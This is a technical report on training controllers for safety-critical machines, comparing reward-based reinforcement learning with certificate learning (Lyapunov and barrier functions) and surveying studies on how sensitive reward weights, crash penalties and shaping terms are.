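# Reward Functions and Certified Policies in Safety-Critical Control

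## Control policies, rewards and certificates

Safety-critical control is the branch of control engineering for machines whose failure can kill or injure people, wreck property or badly damage the environment. Cars, aircraft, drones, pacemakers and power stations are examples. In each, a controller repeatedly reads measurements and computes what the motors, brakes or valves should do next. Engineers can derive a controller from equations or train one, usually a neural network.

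There are two broad ways to train a controller. In reinforcement learning, the designer writes a reward function that scores behaviour step by step, and an algorithm searches for the controller with the highest total score. In certificate learning, the algorithm searches for a controller together with a second function, the certificate, whose properties prove that the controlled machine stays safe or reaches its goal. Both methods require a person to set some numbers by hand, and much of the practical difference between them is in how many numbers there are and how much the result depends on them.

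### The feedback loop

Control theorists describe a machine by its state x, a list of numbers that suffice to predict what the machine will do next. For a pendulum, these are the angle and the speed of rotation. The control input u is whatever the controller can set, such as the torque of a motor. A model of the dynamics, x' = f(x, u), gives the state's rate of change for each state and input.

A policy, or controller, is a function π that maps the state to an input, u = π(x). Substituting the policy into the model gives the closed-loop system x' = f(x, π(x)), which has no free input, so the starting state determines the whole trajectory. Proofs of a policy's safety or stability are proofs about this closed-loop system. Retraining the policy changes the system, so the old proof may no longer hold.

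### Rewards and the task they stand in for

Reinforcement learning describes the system slightly differently, as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward. "Markov" means that, once the current state and action are known, the earlier history doesn't change these probabilities. Sampling a control system at regular intervals gives such a process, with the inputs u as its actions.

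The reward function assigns a number to each step. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later, and the return is the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return. A reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37% of its value at γ = 0.99 but less than 0.003% at γ = 0.9.

The task metric measures what the designer wants, such as trips completed without a collision. Such a metric gives only one verdict per trip, at the end, which provides very little to learn from, so designers write a separate reward that gives feedback at every step. The policy with the higher reward can then be worse on the task metric. Suppose a car earns one point per metre and loses 50 points for a collision. A fast policy that covers 1,000 metres per trip and collides on one trip in ten averages 995 points, while a careful policy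 that covers 900 metres and never collides averages 900. The careful policy scores higher only if the collision penalty exceeds 1,000 points, and the task metric doesn't specify that number. The penalty is an example of a reward weight, the factor that sets how much one term of a reward counts relative to the others.

### Safety, stability and optimality

*Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes three properties one might want in a policy. A policy is safe if no trajectory from the permitted starting states ever enters a given unsafe set. It is stable, as the term is used here, if trajectories that start near the goal stay near it and converge to it. It is optimal if it earns the highest return.

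Safety, stability and optimality do not imply one another. For example, suppose a delivery robot is on an open floor with a stairwell between it and its charging dock. Standing still is safe, but the robot never reaches the dock. This policy is also optimal if the reward penalizes only energy use. Driving straight at the dock converges to it but crosses the stairwell, and doing so at top speed is optimal if the reward penalizes only distance from the dock. A slow, wide detour is both safe and stable, but it is not optimal under either reward.

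Jin and colleagues argue for a partial ordering in which optimality generally implies stability, and stability is a stricter form of safety. Both claims need conditions. The argument for the first is that an optimal policy's value function (the best total cost or reward obtainable from each state) serves as a proof of stability. This argument can fail when future costs are discounted. Consider a system whose state doubles at every step without control, x_next = 2x + u, with a cost of x² + u² per step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.2, the optimal policy is roughly u = −0.62x, which gives x_next = 1.38x. The policy is optimal even though the state grows by 38% a step indefinitely, because discounting gives future costs so little weight. For this system, the optimal policy is stabilizing once γ exceeds one third, well below the values people normally use, but the threshold depends on the dynamics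 and on how heavily the cost function weights control effort.

A stable system can still enter unsafe states. A standard example is x' = −x + xy, y' = −y. Every trajectory ends at the origin, but the explicit solution in *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) shows that x can grow exponentially on the way there. Starting from x = 1 and y = 5, x climbs to about 10.9 before it falls, so the system enters the unsafe set if states with x above 10 are unsafe.

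### The Lyapunov and barrier conditions

A certificate is a function of the state that proves a property of the closed-loop system if it satisfies certain inequalities at every state in a region. Certificates are useful because they avoid the need to compute trajectories, which have no usable formula for most nonlinear systems.

The oldest kind is the Lyapunov function, which dates from 1892 and proves stability. With the goal at the origin, the conditions on a smooth function V are:

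- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 everywhere else
- ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) < 0 everywhere except at the origin

The expression in the second condition is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. V is like height in a valley with the goal at the bottom. The closed-loop system always moves downhill, so a trajectory that starts inside a contour line can't climb out. To cover every starting state, V must also grow without limit in all directions.

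Often the second condition holds only near the goal. It's tempting to conclude that every state where V decreases will converge, but a trajectory can go downhill and still leave the area in which the inequality holds. The correct claim, which *DSOS and SDSOS Optimization* (2017) uses, concerns a whole level set: if V decreases throughout the set where V(x) ≤ c, then that set lies inside the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system converges. (The set also has to be bounded.)

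A barrier function proves safety. *On Completeness of SDP-Based Barrier Certificate Synthesis over Unbounded Domains* (2023) credits the idea to Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie. In its simplest form, a barrier function B satisfies three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state
- ∇B(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≤ 0 everywhere

*Engineering and Business Applications of Sum of Squares Polynomials* (Hall, 2019) gives the proof in a few lines. B starts at or below zero and never increases, so the system never reaches an unsafe state, because B is positive in every unsafe state.

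The third condition is stricter than necessary, since it stops B from rising even deep inside the safe set. Jin and colleagues use a looser version, commonly written as ∇B · f ≤ −κB for some positive number κ. Where B is −1, it may rise at a rate of up to κ. Where B is −0.1, the limit is a tenth of that, and at the boundary, where B is 0, it may not rise at all. The designer chooses κ, so even this textbook condition has a parameter that may need tuning.

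In this report, B is at most zero on the certified safe set and positive on unsafe states, as in Hall, Jin and colleagues, and in the main survey of the field, *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022). Many of the original papers use the opposite sign. For example, *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) requires B to be at least zero on starting states and negative on unsafe ones. The mathematics is the same with every inequality flipped.

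Subtracting a constant c from a Lyapunov function V gives a barrier function for the level set V ≤ c. A stability proof therefore establishes safety whenever some level set contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones. But the level sets may be very large. For the counterexample above, a known Lyapunov function is V = ln(1 + x²) + y². Its level set through the point (1, 5) extends to x ≈ 380,000, so V proves convergence but does not help show that x stays below 10.

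A proof that a controller is safe does not guarantee that it will reach its goal. Dawson and colleagues describe controllers in which the barrier condition is a hard constraint and progress towards the goal is only a soft one. Such a controller can deadlock, meaning it gets stuck at a point where no safe direction leads closer to the goal.

### Finding certificates before neural networks

Lyapunov functions are easy to find for stable linear systems, because a quadratic one always exists and standard numerical software can compute it by solving a matrix equation. For nonlinear systems, Hall quotes a converse theorem that a system with continuous dynamics has a smooth Lyapunov function if it converges from all starting states. But the theorem doesn't provide a practical way to compute that function.

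That left intuition, often guided by physical energy, and a lot of trial and error. In *Global Lyapunov functions*, Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) give some idea of how hard this is. They gave 25 first-year master's students, all taking a course on the subject, 30 minutes to work on three small polynomial systems each. The students solved about 9% of the 75 problems, although existing software could solve all of them.

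The software uses sum-of-squares optimisation, which since the early 2000s has given engineers a systematic method for systems with polynomial dynamics. Deciding whether a polynomial is ever negative is hard in general, even at degree four, but a polynomial that is a sum of squares is never negative. For instance, 2x² − 2xy + y² equals x² + (x − y)². Finding such a decomposition amounts to solving a semidefinite programme, a convex optimisation problem over matrices that solvers handle well. The engineer fixes the degree of a candidate Lyapunov function V and uses the solver to find coefficients that make both V and its rate of decrease sums of squares, with some care over strict positivity. Hall applies this method to a two-variable model of a jet engine. At degree two the solver returns only V = 0, which is useless, but at degree four it finds a valid Lyapunov function.

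The first limit was the size of the semidefinite programme. For a polynomial of degree 2d in n variables, its matrix has (n + d)!/(n! d!) rows, as *Global Stability Analysis of Fluid Flows using Sum-of-Squares* (2011) sets out. At degree four, the matrix has 28 rows for 6 states, 91 for 12 and 496 for 30. Run times rise much faster than the number of rows. In the pendulum experiments that *DSOS and SDSOS Optimization* reports, one commercial solver took 0.84 seconds to certify a region of attraction with 6 states and about 25 minutes with 12, and it ran out of memory at 14.

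Some stable polynomial systems have no polynomial certificate. The system x' = −x + xy, y' = −y, for example, has none of any degree. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, disproved a standing conjecture that stable systems with more symmetry would have one. Their counterexample is a stable two-variable cubic system that has a simple explicit Lyapunov function but no polynomial one.

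The third limit, probably the most serious for training controllers, is that the search is convex only while the policy is fixed. If the policy is also unknown, its coefficients multiply those of V, which makes the problem nonconvex. The usual workaround, which Hall describes, is to alternate between improving the certificate with the policy fixed and improving the policy with the certificate fixed. Dawson and colleagues note that the joint search often runs into numerical problems.

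*DSOS and SDSOS Optimization* eases these limits by replacing the sum-of-squares test with a more conservative one that takes less computation. In about 22 minutes, it finds a policy and a certificate for balancing a 30-state model of the Atlas humanoid robot on one toe, but only with a linear policy and a quadratic V. Nezvadovitz and Rosen (2026), in *Practical Semialgebraic Optimization via Sparse Sample-Based Sum-of-Squares Programming*, solve far larger problems by working from sampled points, though their demonstrations are in estimation and motion planning rather than certificate search.

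Another approach, simulation-guided synthesis, is the closest to current neural methods. The engineer picks a fixed set of building-block functions, samples many states, and solves for a combination that satisfies the inequalities at those samples. A solver then searches for a counterexample, a state where that combination fails, and adds it to the samples for another round. Dawson and colleagues point out that if no combination works, the engineer learns only that the building blocks were a poor choice. Neural networks are attractive because they can represent a much wider range of functions, which removes most of that choice, and because they don't need polynomial dynamics.

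### Two meanings of "certified"

In this field, a policy is certified if there is a mathematical proof that the certificate's inequalities hold at every state in some region of a model, so the modeled closed-loop system has the property in question. Inequalities that hold at sampled states may fail at others. Verification is the separate step that proves they hold throughout the region.

In aviation, rail or the car industry, "certified" usually means that an authority or an assessor has accepted a documented case that a particular product is safe enough for a particular use. That case covers the hardware, the software, the development process and the people involved. A barrier function could be one piece of evidence in the case, but it can't replace the rest.

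The two meanings differ mostly because the model differs from the machine. Cao and colleagues prove in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, that their certificate conditions imply stability and safety, but they still state the guarantee for the system under explicit assumptions. In the pendulum experiments, for example, the researchers replaced the closed-loop dynamics with a third-order Taylor approximation, because sum-of-squares methods need polynomials and a pendulum's equations contain sines and cosines. They certified a region of attraction for that approximation. Whether a real pendulum converges from the same starting states depends on how closely the approximation matches it, which the certificate does not cover.

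## Why the weights in a reward function are hard to set

Unlike a certificate, reinforcement learning does not need an explicit model of the machine, because the algorithm learns by trial and error on a simulator or on the machine itself. But a person has to write the reward function. The earlier car example had only one number to get right, the collision penalty, while rewards for real control tasks contain several.

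This difficulty is easy to miss in much of the research literature. Roy (2024) points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most studies report results on established benchmarks that come with a ready-made reward. In a real application, the choice of reward can decide whether the project succeeds.

### The additive reward

A typical reward for a vehicle adds up, at each step, the things the designer cares about:

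r = w_p · progress − w_c · collision − w_e · u² − w_j · (u − u_previous)² − w_t

Progress is the distance covered along the route since the last step, in metres. Collision is 1 if the vehicle has just hit something and 0 otherwise. The term u² measures control effort, and the squared change in u measures how jerky the ride is, as a proxy for discomfort. The last weight, w_t, is a fixed penalty for time, applied at each step.

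These terms have different units, so the weights determine how much of one is worth a given amount of another. The ratio w_c/w_p is the number of metres of progress that make up for one collision. A higher w_e saves energy and wear but penalizes hard braking more, even in an emergency. A higher w_j gives a smoother ride but slower swerves. A higher w_t discourages delay but makes risky shortcuts more attractive. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so only the ratios matter, and setting the five weights amounts to making four choices.

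The trade-offs between penalties also depend on settings that look unrelated, such as the control frequency. The reward function penalises a collision once but penalises effort at every step. If an engineer doubles the control frequency from 20 to 40 steps a second and leaves the weights alone, the total effort penalty for the same manoeuvre roughly doubles, while the collision penalty stays the same.

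Lee and Kong (2025), in *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance*, use a reward of this kind to train a policy for a skidding car. The weights are 0.8 for distance from obstacles, 0.2 for forward progress, and 0.2 for a bundle of comfort and stability terms. An episode ends with a bonus of 50 points if it succeeds and a penalty of 50 if it fails. At 0.2 points per metre, the failure penalty equals the reward for 250 metres of forward progress. The weights therefore imply a trade-off between failure and distance that nobody would write as a safety requirement.

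### One penalty and two routes

The right crash penalty depends heavily on facts the designer doesn't have. Suppose a robot can take a fast route of 10 steps, with a 2% risk of crashing at the end, or a safe route of 20 steps with no risk. The robot loses 1 point for each step and P points for a crash. On average it loses 10 + 0.02P points on the fast route and 20 on the safe route, so the safe route is better only if P is more than 500.

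If the crash risk on the fast route is 0.2%, the crash penalty P must exceed 5,000. To choose P, the designer needs to know the crash risk of a policy that doesn't exist yet. Measuring that risk once the policy exists is slow, because a 0.2% risk produces one crash in 500 trips on average. Whatever the value of P, a shortcut that saves ten steps still earns a higher expected reward if its crash risk is below 10/P.

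No fixed crash penalty P suits both a policy that is still learning to drive and one that already can. Suppose a beginner crashes on 30% of its attempts at the safe 20-step route and on half its attempts at the fast one. It can also stand still until the episode ends after 100 steps, which loses 100 points. An attempt at the safe route loses 20 + 0.3P points on average, so standing still scores better once P exceeds about 267. A penalty below 267 keeps the beginner moving but eventually produces a policy that takes the fast route. A penalty above 500 favours the safe route for a competent policy, but the beginner may never become competent, because standing still scores best.

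The designer could start with a low penalty and raise it during training, but would then have to choose a schedule. Another option is to add a bonus of G points for arriving. The safe route is then better when P + G exceeds 500, and the beginner does better by trying when P is below roughly 267 + 2.3G. Some value of P satisfies both conditions if G is more than 70, but at a crash risk of 0.2%, G has to be more than 1,420. The bonus solves the problem, but the designer then has to set a second number that depends on the same unknown risk.

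Discounting also changes how large a crash penalty needs to be. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a penalty of 500 for a crash 20 steps away counts for only about 61 points in the current decision, because it is multiplied by 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. If a manoeuvre saves 10 points immediately but carries a 2% risk of a crash 20 steps later, a penalty above 500 is enough to deter it without discounting. That threshold rises to about 610 at γ = 0.99 and about 4,100 at γ = 0.9.

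Discounting can also have the opposite effect. In the two-route example, the safe route's ten extra steps come after the point where the fast route might crash, so discounting shrinks their contribution to the total reward more than it shrinks the crash penalty. At γ = 0.9, the threshold falls from 500 to about 326. A designer who changes the discount factor to make training more stable therefore also changes how much a crash counts, in a direction that depends on the task.

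### Reward shaping

Designers also add terms only to guide the learner, a practice called reward shaping. A carelessly chosen term can change which policy is optimal.

In the standard example, from 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but didn't penalize it for driving away, so it learned to ride in circles near the starting point. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which terms can be added to a reward without causing this problem. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides of the same title about their paper, illustrates the bicycle's mistake with four positions in a row. Each step loses 1 point, and reaching the goal beyond them earns 100. If each step in the right direction also earns 3 points, a step forward gains 2 points overall and a step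 back loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point every two steps by going back and forth. With no discounting, it can always increase its total reward by delaying its arrival.

The remedy is to charge for moving away exactly what the designer pays for moving closer. In general, the designer picks a potential Φ, a function that gives each state a number, and adds the following term to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

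F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions, a step forward still earns 2 points but a step back loses 4. A loop loses 2 points overall, the same as before shaping.

This works in general because the potentials of the intermediate states cancel. Over a trajectory from s₀ to s_T, the discounted shaping terms sum to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). In an endless task with a bounded potential and γ below 1, the first term goes to zero as T grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀) under every policy. Shaping therefore changes Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The values of all actions available in a state change by the same amount, so the ranking of those actions stays the same.

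In tasks that end, the potential should be zero at every state where an episode can stop. Otherwise the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) depends on where the episode stops. For example, if Φ measures nearness to the destination, a car that crashes close to it scores better than one that crashes far away.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added term that isn't a difference of potentials can make the optimal policy worse in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task's dynamics. An ad hoc bonus may be harmless in a particular case, but this isn't guaranteed in general.

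A good potential Φ approximates the optimal value function. If it equals that function, the best achievable return from every state becomes zero, and the next step alone is enough to tell whether an action was a mistake. For example, in a grid world where each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8, a reasonable potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Wiewiora (2011) showed that potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as starting the algorithm's Q-values at Φ, so a good potential gives the learner better initial estimates without changing the task.

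This also means that potential-based shaping can't repair a badly weighted reward. If the crash penalty in the two-route example is 400, the fast route remains optimal under any potential. With a penalty of 500, the beginner still scores higher by standing still than by trying, whatever the potential. This kind of shaping speeds up the search for the optimal policy, but the original weights determine what that policy is.

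In practice, many designers give up the guarantee. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated running humanoid, notes that most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler, direct shaping. The shaping terms then become part of what the policy optimizes, so their weights must be set as carefully as those on collisions and progress.

### When a finite penalty is enough

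The two-route example does not show whether a large enough penalty can ever guarantee safety. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions* that it can for systems in which the current state and input fully determine the next state.

In some states, failure hasn't happened yet but is already unavoidable. A car doing 100 km/h ten metres from a wall hasn't crashed, but no control input can prevent the crash. The viability kernel is the set of all states from which some policy avoids failure forever. A policy is safe if it keeps the system in the kernel once it is there, so the penalty has to make leaving the kernel always score worse than staying.

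Suppose that from any doomed state, failure follows within at most T steps, however cleverly the policy delays it. Then there is a finite threshold p*, and with any penalty above p* the optimal policies are all safe. They are also the best of the safe policies on the original reward, so the penalty costs nothing in performance. For a system that moves in discrete steps, the threshold is

p* = [R(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + Δ/γ − V_min] / γᵀ

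The first term in the brackets bounds the reward a system outside the kernel can collect before it fails, where R is the highest reward per step there. Δ is the highest reward for a step that doesn't end in the kernel minus the lowest for a step that does. V_min is the lowest value of any state in the kernel under the best safe policy. The brackets therefore measure how much more reward the system can get by failing than by staying safe, before the penalty is counted. Dividing by γᵀ compensates for discounting, which shrinks the penalty because it can arrive up to T steps late. With T = 100, this division multiplies the threshold by 2.7 at γ = 0.99 and by about 38,000 at γ = 0.9.

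Massiani and colleagues illustrate the formula with a robot on a shelf, in continuous time. The robot loses a point per second everywhere on the shelf except at the far end. If it drives off the near edge, it earns a point per second while it falls, and then it breaks. With a discounting time constant of 1 second and a shelf that takes 5 seconds to cross, the formula gives a minimum penalty for breaking of about 4.4 when the fall takes 1 second and about 295 when it takes 5 seconds. It is therefore better to penalize the earliest sign of an unavoidable failure. For a drone, that might mean penalizing a tilt from which it can't recover instead of waiting for it to hit the ground.

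Other terms in the reward also change how large the failure penalty must be. The same paper computes optimal policies by brute force for a simplified satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, with γ = 0.6. If the only reward is 1 point for being at the target state, any positive penalty is enough. Rewarding the satellite for being near the target position regardless of speed raises the required penalty to 111, because failure is already unavoidable from some of the rewarded states. A reward that instead subtracts points for high speed and thruster effort requires a penalty of 136, because the deductions make some safe states look worse than failing. Ordinary terms for comfort and effort can thus require a collision weight more than a hundred times the size of the other rewards.

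The threshold is seldom known in advance, because its ingredients are hard to come by. The designer would need the boundary of the viability kernel, the longest possible delay before failure, and V_min. The last of these is the value of the best safe policy at its worst starting point, and finding that policy is the problem the penalty was meant to solve. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) gives a cruder condition with fewer unknowns. There, the system pays C points at every step, forever, once it is in an unsafe state. It is enough that

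C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step and H is the number of steps within which a doomed state must become an unsafe one. With rewards between −1 and 0, γ = 0.99 and H = 50, C has to exceed about 1.65 per step, equivalent to a single penalty of about 165. The designer knows the range of the rewards and the discount factor. H still depends on the dynamics.

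Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that a very large penalty can cause poor exploration and numerical trouble in practice, although in theory any penalty above the threshold does no harm. The beginner who stands still is an example of poor exploration. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) describes the same trade-off, in which too small a penalty leaves the policy unsafe and too large a one slows learning. The paper derives a bound on the penalty needed from how controllable the environment is and how long it takes to cross, and its algorithm estimates the penalty during training.

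The theorem assumes exact value functions, but practical algorithms approximate them with neural networks, and whether a finite penalty still ensures safety in that case is an open question. The theorem also assumes that complete safety is possible. When some risk is unavoidable and the designer wants to limit it, a penalty can be unsuitable. Massiani and colleagues give an example with two actions, one that earns nothing and one that earns a point and then leads to failure. The designer will accept the risky action up to 10% of the time. The optimal policy always takes that action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every policy scores the same. No penalty therefore singles out the policy that takes the risky action 10% of the time, which is one reason some researchers impose an explicit constraint on risk instead.

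Despite these caveats, the result connects rewards with certificates. In continuous time, with a penalty above the threshold, the optimal value function is higher everywhere inside the viability kernel than outside it. Under some smoothness conditions, a suitable constant minus this value function is a barrier function for the kernel. Reinforcement learning would then produce a certificate as a by-product, if it could compute the value function exactly and the designer had set the penalty high enough.

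### Experiments that vary the weights

Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017) gave an early demonstration with neural networks in *OptLayer*. They trained a simulated two-joint arm to reach a randomly placed target in the plane without touching a randomly placed obstacle. The arm lost points in proportion to its distance from the target and gained 2 points for each step spent within 3 cm of it. A collision ended the episode and subtracted 20 points times a weight, which they set to 1, 5, 10 or 50. At each setting, they trained for 15,000 episodes of up to 200 steps and averaged the results over three runs.

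At a weight of 1, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle. The 20-point collision penalty equaled the bonus for ten steps near the target, so the arm got more reward by rushing there and occasionally hitting something. At a weight of 50, the penalty was 1,000 points, while the proximity bonus could add at most 400 per episode. The arm collided less but stayed near its starting position and ignored the targets. Weights of 5 and 10 gave similar total rewards, but the arm collided half as often at 10. A designer who compared only the reward curves could easily have picked 5.

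Pham and colleagues varied one weight by a factor of 50. Lee and Kong made much smaller changes to three weights in their study of oversteer. In a detailed vehicle simulator, they sent a car over a kick plate, which knocks the rear wheels sideways, on a three-lane road with 40% of normal friction and up to two obstacles 30 to 70 metres ahead. An episode counted as a success if the car regained its grip without spinning, leaving the road or hitting anything. With the original weights, which they chose by reasoning about priorities, the policy succeeded in 81.8% of 500 episodes. They judged that 87 of the 91 failures were physically unavoidable, so a better policy could have prevented at most four.

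They then changed one weight at a time, trained a new policy and tested it on 100 episodes.

| Reward weight | Original value | New value | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from obstacles | 0.8 | 0.4 | 78% |
| Distance from obstacles | 0.8 | 1.2 | 65% |
| Progress | 0.2 | 0.1 | 59% |
| Progress | 0.2 | 0.3 | 73% |
| Comfort and stability | 0.2 | 0.1 | 38% |
| Comfort and stability | 0.2 | 0.3 | 66% |

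All six changes lowered the success rate, in a pattern a designer wouldn't guess. Putting more weight on distance from obstacles made the car less safe, possibly because it became too cautious while recovering from the skid. Halving that weight made little difference. Halving the weight on comfort and stability did the most damage. That term's stated aims include passenger comfort and staying close to the original path, but it also penalizes sideways slip, which probably explains why halving its weight did so much harm. When Lee and Kong kept the original policy but made the road 20% more slippery, the success rate fell to 37%, about the same as after halving this weight.

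With 100 episodes per setting, the standard error is between 4 and 5 percentage points, so the difference between 78% and 81.8% could be chance, but the falls to 59% and 38% are too large to be. The sensitivity test results don't include the variation between training runs with identical weights, which is a larger source of uncertainty. The test also didn't vary the five scale values inside the reward terms, such as the 5-metre distance at which the safety term changes sign.

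*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, November 2026) shows that a missing term can matter more than any weight. A simulated robot arm has to reach a goal on the far side of two pillars. The policy doesn't observe the pillars, but they stand in nearly the same place in every episode, so it can learn where they are from the rewards. The reward has eight terms, including the distance to the goal, a bonus for arriving, a collision penalty and a penalty for each step. The term under study penalizes coming within 8 cm of a pillar, and the penalty grows as the arm gets closer. Hao notes that this term is deliberately not potential-based, because it is meant to change the optimal policy.

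The rule for ending an episode affected whether the policy learned anything. In preliminary runs, a collision ended the episode, and without the proximity term the policy collapsed to a 100% collision rate during training. Hao doesn't identify the cause, but it may be the reward. A policy that hasn't learned to reach the goal loses points at every step, for up to 100 steps, and a collision stops the losses by ending the episode. Hao solved this in the main experiments by letting the arm pass through the pillars, with a penalty of 0.2 points per step.

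The main experiments trained policies with pillars of 30 mm radius and tested them with pillars of up to 55 mm. In the table, a trip is safe if the arm reaches the goal without colliding, and clearance is the smallest gap between the arm and the pillar during the trip.

| Proximity weight | Collision penalty | Clearance at 30 mm | Safe trips at 30 mm | Safe trips at 55 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 9.5% |
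| None | 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 8.8% |
| None | 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 18.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.2 | 25.0 mm | 91.0% | 51.8% |
| 1.5 (default) | 0.2 | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 89.4% |
| 3.0 | 0.2 | 67.8 mm | 55.6% | 54.4% |

The first and fifth rows average 30 training runs and the others 10. The default policies with and without the proximity term look equally good on the training pillars and differ only when the pillars are thicker. A reward that penalizes only contact is the same 1 mm from a pillar as 50 mm from it, and the step cost favours the shortest path, so the arm learns to pass very close to the pillars. Raising the collision penalty by a factor of 25 or 50 changes this little. A penalty of 10 reduced collisions on the training pillars from 6.5% to 1.0%, but only 2 of the 10 runs stayed safe on most trips at the largest radius, compared with all 30 runs that used the default proximity term.

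Hiding the pillars from the policy didn't cause the failures. When Hao added the pillars' positions and clearances to the policy's inputs, the version without the proximity term still collided in 83% of episodes at the largest radius. Two other reinforcement learning algorithms produced the same pattern. However, these results come from one simulated task in which the arm can pass through the pillars, and a penalty above 10 might still work.

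The proximity term is also hard to tune. Halving its weight leaves a clearance of 25 mm, which is exactly how much the largest pillars exceed the training size, and the arm collides in 43% of episodes with those pillars. Doubling the weight almost eliminates collisions, but in 3 of the 10 runs the arm never learned to reach the goal. The term's 8 cm range must also be set, and reducing it to 4 cm has about the same effect as halving the weight.

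All three studies changed one weight at a time because testing combinations takes too much training, so they show little about how the weights interact. Hao's reward, for example, has seven adjustable weights, and trying three values of each in every combination would take 2,187 settings. At ten training runs per setting, that is nearly 22,000 runs for a single task.

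## How engineers tune rewards in practice, and attempts to automate it

Most engineers set reward weights by trial and error. They write a reward, train a policy, watch what it does, adjust the reward and train again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners about their most recent reward, and 92% had designed it this way.

An engineer who tunes a reward this way sees how it works with one algorithm, one group of settings and the situations that come up in training. Booth and colleagues asked whether such a reward still works when the algorithm or settings change, and whether it still describes the task.

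### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

Their test task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with walls, food in one corner and water in another. A simulated creature can move, eat or drink, and an episode lasts 200 steps. The creature is hungry whenever it didn't eat on the previous step. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The task metric is the number of steps on which the creature isn't hungry.

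A reward for this task assigns a number to each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The task metric corresponds to the reward (0, 0, 1, 1). Booth and colleagues allowed nine values for each number, from −1 to 1, and discarded combinations that obviously favour staying at the water. For each of the 5,196 remaining rewards, they trained ten policies with Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, at several discount factors and learning rates. They then ranked the rewards by how many steps the creature spent fed over all of training.

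Booth and colleagues compared these rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Between pairs of discount factors (0.99, 0.8 and 0.5), tau ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, so a reward that works well at one discount factor can work poorly at another. With the reward (−1, −1, −1, 0.1), for example, the creature was fed for about 94,000 of a possible 400,000 steps at a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 13,000 at 0.99.

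Some disagreement between discount factors is expected, because the discount factor helps determine which policy is optimal. The learning rate does not affect which policy is optimal, yet tau between the two learning rates was only 0.11.

Deep reinforcement learning was too slow to run on thousands of rewards, so Booth and colleagues compared algorithms on 107 rewards that people had written. Tau was 0.25 for PPO and A2C, two related algorithms, and between −0.08 and 0.13 for the other five pairs. In one extreme case, the creature spent 232,055 steps fed when trained with the DDQN algorithm and 107 when trained with A2C on the same reward. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000.

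These correlations probably overstate the problem somewhat. Random variation between training runs pushes them towards zero. The score also counts fed steps throughout training, so a reward that only slows learning ranks low even if the final policy is good.

Booth and colleagues call this problem reward overfitting, and it makes many comparisons between algorithms unfair. Suppose a researcher tunes a reward with DDQN, ends up with the one in the extreme case above, and uses it to compare DDQN with A2C. A2C will look incapable of the task, even though it does well when the reward is the plain task metric. The same problem affects studies that remove one component of an algorithm to see whether it matters. If the researcher tuned the reward with the component in place, removing that component may lower performance only because the reward no longer suits the algorithm.

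Their remedy is to define two reward functions. The first states the task and stays fixed, and researchers use it to score every policy. The second is a setting of the learning algorithm, and researchers can tune it separately for each algorithm. A fair comparison would also need to give each algorithm a similar amount of tuning. This also matters when comparing reward-based with certificate-based training.

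### Thirty experts on a small grid

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, design a reward for Hungry Thirsty. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. The ten best results earned a $10 bonus. The first 12 people worked on a 6 × 6 grid and struggled, so the other 18 got a 4 × 4 grid.

The reward had to work wherever the food and water were. On a grid this small, a computer can work out the optimal policy for a reward almost exactly, so failures caused by a bad reward can be told apart from failures caused by bad training. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53%) had written a reward that did not encode the task.

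None of them needed to take that risk, because every available algorithm could learn from the task metric alone. Even so, 97% added shaping.

Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted it, meaning that a reward they had tried and rejected did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. The threshold for a clear difference was low, at 20,000 extra fed steps over 5,000 episodes, or four per episode, but some gaps were far larger. One participant rejected a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN in favour of one that scored 1,031.

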